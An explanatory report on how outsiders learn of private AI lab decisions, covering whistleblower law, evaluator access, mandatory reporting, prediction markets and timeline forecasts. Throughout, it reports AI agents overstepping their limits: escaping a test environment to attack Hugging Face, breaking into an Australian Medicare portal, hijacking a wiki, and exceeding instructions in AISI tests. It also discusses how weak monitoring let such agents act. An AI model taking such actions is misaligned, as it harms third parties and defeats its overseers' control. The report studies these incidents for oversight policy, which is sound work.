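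David Robinson, who left OpenAI a few weeks later, gave more detail. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its practice of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports.

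OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safeguards and would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Recent events partly supported both sides. OpenAI had interrupted some of Astra's training and cancelled Astra 6.1, which was consistent with its reply. But in July its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face after escaping a test environment, the kind of failure Robinson described.

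Outsiders can check some of these statements far more easily than others.

| Claim | Made by | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff believe AI could kill everyone | Coxon | Yes, two senior colleagues confirmed it |
| AI models broke out of test environments and into real companies | Marks | Yes, with the companies affected |
| He never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of aviation or nuclear safety | Robinson | Partly, from staff members' published careers |
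| OpenAI's staff are too busy to consider large changes | Robinson | Only by asking other employees |
| Neither lab acts responsibly | Coxon | No, it is a judgement |

Most claims that outsiders can check are about past events. Neither man disclosed an unannounced launch, pause or change of leadership, so their warnings would have done little to improve a forecast of any particular decision. A forecaster could reasonably use them to revise an estimate of how often a lab will have accidents or cut corners.

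### Confidentiality and legal protection

Some warnings from insiders are vague partly because nearly all lab employees sign confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that such agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. Without those details, outsiders couldn't judge how serious the concerns were, but providing them could have put the signatories at legal risk.

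Labs dismiss people over alleged leaks. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo reported a 2024 case involving Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling advanced AI. He later said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three deny wrongdoing. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluator METR during the investigation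 of the Hugging Face attack.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had violated "clear policies". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Either way, the firings may discourage leaks, because employees who aren't sure why Korbak was fired have good reason to keep quiet. He had posted on September 11 that he was very happy to be allowed to criticise the company, and news of his firing broke less than three weeks later.

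California has the most specific protection for lab employees. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing or silencing employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The act also requires the biggest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An older California law protects employees more broadly, but it covers reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries lab employees is legal.

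Wang, Korbak and Balesni may have held jobs that the new protection covers, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. Coxon worked on how to train models, so the act probably would not have covered him even if he had reported a specific danger to the attorney general. Neither law protects an employee who tells a journalist about a launch date.

Insiders who go public have more protection in the European Union. Its Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects employees, former employees and contractors who report to their company or to the authorities. They may also go to the press if an official report brings no proper response within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. National laws put the directive into effect, so it is likely to help someone in a lab's Dublin or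 Paris office more than someone in San Francisco.

In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect employees and contractors at AI companies who report serious dangers to managers, federal agencies or Congress, even if no law has been broken, and would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. It does not appear to have become law. Federal rules currently protect mainly people who report violations of existing laws, for example to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

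### Leaks that changed what companies did

Some leaks have had quick, clear results. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained it, some of them with Altman's signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had released former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their shares.

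This leak avoided most of the obstacles that make launch rumours hard to use. Vox had the documents, and many former employees had received the same terms and could confirm them separately. The rule was already in force, so OpenAI could not make the story false by changing its plans. The company could also correct the problem easily by writing to the people affected.

Meta reacted even faster in August 2025, after Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, before the story appeared. Google took longer in 2018, when its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, became public. Thousands of employees signed a protest, and about three months after the first press report, Google told staff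 it would not renew the contract.

All three leaks concerned existing documents or contracts that embarrassed the company, and people remember them because they worked. They are weak evidence that a general warning or a leak about a future launch would have the same effect. Still, someone who demanded a probability above 50% before asking questions would have been slow to follow up even these stories when they were only rumours.

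General warnings may influence labs in ways that are harder to trace. Amodei published his call for slower AI progress about a week after Coxon's post, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. Coxon's post may have contributed. But more than 1,300 employees of leading labs had already signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow AI development, and the labs were dealing with a series of security incidents, so Amodei might have written the essay anyway.

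## What outside overseers can learn, and when

Besides leaks and market prices, overseers can draw on reports that some laws require from labs and on the access that some labs give evaluators. They still hear of most private decisions only after the lab has acted. In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but non-public examples gave METR a worse opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. The Australian government had less information. An OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites, and the government learned of it almost three months later.

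### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered the models the company had by July 15, including an internal-only model it called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from very low in its previous report to low. It argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

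Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

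Someone who read only the public version could have been right about the current risk and still have trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake becomes more serious as models improve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and a 1% chance of succeeding if nobody stops it. If monitoring stops 90% of attempts, the yearly risk is 0.01%. If it stops only half, the risk is 0.05%. If a later model is just as likely to make an attempt but has a 30% chance of succeeding, those risks rise to 0.3% and 1.5%. Two readers with different estimates of the monitoring might therefore agree that the first model's risk is low but disagree about whether the lab should use the later one.

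The public version did contain some warnings. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems that Anthropic disclosed in that version, including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. A careful reader had reason to trust the monitoring less but could not tell how much less.

METR's agreement is fairly weak evidence that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, and they were not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact parts of it, although it redacted nothing. The review came out on October 20, about 14 weeks after the report's July 15 cut-off, and by then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

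### What evaluators see

METR has worked with Anthropic under several arrangements. METR (2026) briefly assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

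The closest arrangement began in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Sizov (2026) described the terms for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Arrangement | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 assessment, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
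| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Automated research review, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |
| Resident team, from October | Internal tools and conversations with staff, much as an employee would | No veto, redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

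Giving METR more access did not always give the public more evidence. METR separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions and a description of the redacted evidence, but had to take the rest on trust. Under the resident team's terms, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

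An evaluator's request for data can also lead a lab to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, Anthropic disclosed three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

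Evaluators who run their own tests depend less on what the lab has noticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 go beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 11 weeks later.

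Some critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a lab's permission can hold it to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to lab employees and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Anthropic compares the resident team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though those examiners have legal powers and METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

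That objection is strongest if METR is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something. But METR has already given outsiders useful information and has been willing to disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version.

An evaluator that assesses only new releases will miss models that a lab keeps for itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. METR (2026) later argued that, for misalignment, such periodic checks were much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The public still did not see the report's results until about nine weeks after the month it covered.

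### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

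| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | About 97 |

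Over half of the delay came before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send the email, and the government took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" and that how it gave notice was also unacceptable. An inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies did not detect the breach themselves.

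On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published advice about the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. It did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier. The agent got no personal information, and the government described the data as not particularly sensitive.

A lab may also learn of an incident after its victim does. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after it was over, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In another case, some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. A stricter reporting deadline would help in the second case,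 but in the first OpenAI needed better monitoring.

### Reporting duties

The European Union, California and New York have laws on the most powerful AI models. Anthropic has also had duties to investors since its shares began trading in November 2026. The table lists the rules most relevant to private decisions.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or the lab learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Most details, though the Commission publishes a list of such models |
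| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Commission and national authorities | Usually the whole report |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | The report, which is exempt from public records requests |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | State Office of Emergency Services | The full assessment, since the lab sends only a summary |
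| California's SB 53 | Public release of a new frontier model | On or before release | The public | Trade secrets and security details |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the lab determines that one has happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |
| US securities law | A director or top executive leaves | Four business days | The public | Earlier discussions and often the reasons |

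The first EU rule is unusual because a lab may have to give notice before it finishes training a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to submit a first report on serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The act's main weakness here is that it may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own work, because it mostly regulates models on the European market.

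SB 53, the California act that also protects some whistleblowers, covers internal use. Labs with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models. They must also send the state the regular summaries listed in the table. But the lab writes both the assessment and the summary, and if it reports every three months, it could use a new model for most of that time before telling the state. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover a model trained with less computing power, however capable that model is.

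Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, has criticised Anthropic for adopting a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Calvin also complained about a draft federal bill Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

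None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the breach had qualified, a 15-day deadline would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by at least two weeks, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward by nearly four weeks. The notice would have gone to an American state office, which might not have told Australia.

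Securities law sets a firm deadline for Anthropic to publicly report the departure of its chief executive, finance chief, another top officer or a director. For a resignation, the deadline runs from when the person gives notice, and the company doesn't have to disclose earlier discussions. If this rule had applied to OpenAI in 2023, its deadline for reporting Altman's dismissal would have been November 22 at the earliest, the day after it announced his return.

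If a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's policies, Anthropic must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director writes about it. That could give outsiders a first-hand account of a boardroom dispute over safety. The rule does not cover most safety researchers, so Anthropic would not have had to report Jacob Coxon's resignation even if its shares had already been trading.

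Investors have no general right to immediate news of every important decision. Anthropic must not mislead them or give important news to favoured investors without telling everyone else. But no specific rule requires a company to announce that it has delayed training a model, so Anthropic could have kept its delay secret for a time, as long as this did not make its other statements misleading. The separate rule on cyber incidents covers attacks on a company's own systems, so it would not apply if one of Anthropic's agents broke into someone else's.

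### Market prices as alarms

A regulator could instead watch prediction markets and question a lab when the price of a contract on a worrying event rises above a set level. Prices are free to read, change within minutes and don't depend on the lab's cooperation. Governments with no legal power over an American company can also use them.

Suppose a regulator follows 180 monthly contracts on decisions such as pauses and dismissals. Traders price 150 of them at 2%, 20 at 15% and 10 at 40%. If the prices are perfectly calibrated, about 10 of the events will happen, including three priced at 2%, three at 15% and four at 40%.

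| Alarm level | Alarms | Correct | False | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At the 30% level, the regulator misses six of ten events and six of its ten alarms are false, even though the traders have made no mistakes. Lowering the level to 10% catches three more events but adds 17 false alarms. If the benefit of an early warning is 50 times the burden of a needless enquiry, the regulator should ask about all 180 contracts, since even a 2% chance is enough to justify asking. It would then be simpler to require regular reports from every lab and ignore the prices.

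Real markets would probably do worse. Polymarket's prices missed many unscheduled geopolitical events even one day ahead, and Manifold's gave no warning of Altman's dismissal. An alarm set at 30% would have gone off on October 10, 2026, when Polymarket's price for a pause at Anthropic was 40%. It would probably have counted as a false alarm, but a regulator who then questioned Anthropic might have learned of the delay seven weeks before the public did.

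If an alarm has real consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. It took $930 to move the GPT-5.5 price five points, so a rival could trigger an official enquiry for a similar sum, and a lab could sell contracts to keep the price below the alarm level. A regulator can limit the damage by responding to alarms only with questions and by ignoring brief jumps in thinly traded markets. Regulators would still get no warning from prices about a model whose existence is secret.

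### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The Medicare breach illustrates the first concern. OpenAI told the Australian government about the flaw its agent had used, and publishing it immediately would have shown other attackers a way in before the government had fixed it.

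This is a good argument against publishing such details, but a weaker one against telling a regulator in confidence. OpenAI could have told Australia about the flaw in August without telling anyone else. Confidential reports still carry some risk, because regulators can leak information or be hacked. The concern about rivals is also reasonable, because a lab that copies a faster training method may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. But the lab has an obvious interest in exaggerating how much of what it withholds would help a rival, and the only outsider who can check is an evaluator who has seen the redacted passages.

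Most mandatory reporting deadlines start when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that searches its records less thoroughly has less to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs, and the finding led to a criminal inquiry into the company. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring labs to monitor their agents and by punishing labs more severely for failing to look than for incidents they report promptly.

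Resident auditors can check whether a lab is looking, which outsiders can't reliably tell from a price or a written report. But a team of six can't follow everything in a company with thousands of employees. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The team would also be more credible if a law guaranteed its access and someone other than the lab could choose its members.

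### Decisions that need advance notice

Overseers need advance notice mainly when a report after the decision would come too late to prevent harm. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, since a lab cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Shorter notice may be enough for a model that a lab offers only through its own service, because the lab can withdraw it, although users could do damage before then.

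Regulators also need advance notice of some internal decisions. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal and other organisations' systems were running inside labs or in tests, often with internet access and without the usual safeguards. A regulator who learned of such a test a week beforehand could ask who was monitoring it and how they would stop it. Regulators can't review every experiment, so they would have to limit the notice requirement to the most capable models. They also need notice before a lab first gives a new model access to its research systems, or switches off monitoring that it has told the public about. SB 53 gives large labs 30 days after a material change to their safety framework to publish the new version, so a lab may already have acted under weaker rules by the time outsiders can object.

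Regulators have less need to know launch dates or product names in advance, even though traders care about them. They also have less need for advance notice of most leadership changes, and a board might be unable to remove a powerful chief executive if it had to warn outsiders first. Pauses should usually be safe to report afterwards, and requiring advance approval could discourage a lab from stopping quickly.

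Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could give its resident evaluators time to test each new frontier model before researchers build on it. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which would just fit within that period.

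## What hidden lab decisions do to AI timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means matching people at most intellectual work. Outsiders base these forecasts mainly on public models, so they can mistake a change in what labs release for a change in how fast AI improves. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project left its forecasts almost unchanged. Three months later it moved them much earlier, mainly because Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data.

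### Where private decisions enter

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting how well AI agents will score on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. The methods start from facts such as a model's release date or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A lab chooses the release date and often keeps the compute secret.

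Labs also decide privately how to divide their compute among pretraining, experiments, serving customers and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If pretraining stops producing better models, outsiders can't easily tell whether the method has reached a limit or the lab has put its effort elsewhere.

Using AI in research matters because the gains can compound, with each model helping to build the next one sooner. A lab can also slow down deliberately, but forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

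Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see inside AI labs. The company proposed publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. But it also dropped a plan for METR to check how it split compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

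### How a release policy can look like progress

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best public score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a pace of about 15 points a year.

Suppose a lab's internal models improve by exactly 15 points a year, and its best public model always matches what the lab had some months earlier. The pace that outsiders see is then

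Public pace = internal pace × (1 − change in the gap / time elapsed)

If the gap shrinks from six months to two over a year, outsiders see 16 months of progress, or 20 points, in 12 months. In the table, an outsider uses last year's public pace to forecast when AI will reach a level 30 points above today's best public model.

| Gap over the past year | Public progress | Outsider's forecast | When the lab gets there |
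|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 months | 15 points | 24 months | 20 months |
| Shrinks from 6 months to 2 | 20 points | 18 months | 22 months |
| Grows from 2 months to 6 | 10 points | 36 months | 18 months |

The lab improves at the same speed in all three cases. Where public progress is slowest, the lab is furthest ahead of its public models, so an outsider should expect the earliest date. Extrapolating from that public progress gives the latest date instead.

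The actual gap between internal and public models varies a good deal. METR's chart of Anthropic's models uses a score similar to Epoch's, and two internal models on it were 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models from the same dates. On LessWrong, dprkay calculated in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that this was only about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. By late 2026 the gap looked larger. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

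Outsiders can't directly compare Anthropic's internal scores with Epoch's because Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on its own benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, so its public scores may level off for a while even if its internal ones keep rising.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results. The questions covered five benchmarks, four risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, the combined revenue of three labs, and public concern about technology.

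| Question | Median forecast | Result | Likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost no miss |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost no miss |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Capability |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Capability |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | Capability and lab reporting |
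| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | 60% | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy risk level | 65% | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level | 30% | Yes | Mostly capability |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | 40% | Void | Lab dropped the category |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster growth, partly old data |

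Forecasts of what models could do were mostly accurate. The largest benchmark miss, on Cybench, came partly from a wrong guess about the labs' behaviour. Many respondents thought labs would avoid reporting high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the trend.

A similar guess may have lowered the forecast for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But Epoch AI thinks the main mistake was about capability: underestimating how much a model could help someone without expertise. The three risk questions that resolved had an average squared error of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to each. The persuasion question couldn't be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

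Lack of information also partly explains why the revenue forecast was too low. AI Digest gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure, which would have been about $22 billion with the correct start. The old data accounts for roughly 40% of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

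Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Those ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents were too confident on the questions where they knew least about the companies.

Even the good results depended partly on what labs and testers chose to measure. The final RE-Bench score came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that other new models might have done better. The respondents were also unusual, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

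### A gold medal in mathematics

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few early forecasters had expected it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the average chance given to an AI gold medal by 2025 was 2.3% among superforecasters (a squared error of 0.95) and 8.6% among AI specialists (0.84). While publicly discussing a bet, the researcher Paul Christiano put the chance below 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

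These forecasts mostly misjudged capability, because in 2022 no lab had a model close to gold to hide. By 2025, outsiders knew that Google DeepMind had missed gold by one point the year before, so a forecaster who still gave 2.3% would have been ignoring strong evidence.

In the last few days, the results of public models were misleading. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, gave the 2025 problems to leading public models, and the best scored 13 points out of 42, short of the 19 needed for bronze. The unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, exactly enough for gold. An outsider who lowered a forecast because of MathArena's result would have reasoned sensibly, but from models much weaker than the labs' unreleased ones.

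Access to a lab might not have helped forecasters much. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, said its gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems surprised many of the company's own researchers. For a forecast of gold to come true, a lab also had to attempt the problems, use enough compute on them and publish the result. The wording of a prediction-market contract could matter too, since the contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

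### METR's estimate at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public measurement, based on Anthropic's benchmark index, was 1.9 times, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

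These differences matter a lot for a timeline. If the new pace held, a milestone 36 months away at the old pace would be 26 months away at 1.4 times that pace, 19 months away at 1.9 times and 12 months away at 2.9 times.

METR disclosed that the key evidence Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR's final range is nearly as wide as the range from the benchmark analysis alone, though the two aren't strictly comparable. The private evidence may have been most useful for explaining the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

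Anthropic knew much of this by August. In its public risk report that month, it wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the factor was close to 2 or much lower, such as 1.2.

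Outsiders could still have worked out some of the acceleration from public evidence. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Anthropic had already published the lower figure in a model report. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule this out. dprkay found that a jump followed by a moderate acceleration also fitted the data quite well.

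The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's power users had reported a median twofold boost to their own work in late 2025, but posters in a LessWrong thread by wunan suspected the figure was inflated. METR also found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its framing and small sample.

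Their caution about surveys was reasonable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress had only doubled in speed. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs and choose which ideas to test.

### OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's compute

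On November 22, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used data on 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased model from the calculation.

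A shorter wait before release can't explain a change that large. If OpenAI's internal pace had stayed the same, the gap between its internal and public models would have had to shrink by more than four years between February and November.

The slow period may partly reflect how OpenAI chose to use its resources. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better at pretraining than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Outsiders could have taken the lack of improvement to mean that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still worked.

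A forecast depends heavily on which trend it extends. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old pace, but less than five months at the new one.

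There are reasons to be cautious about the new pace. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

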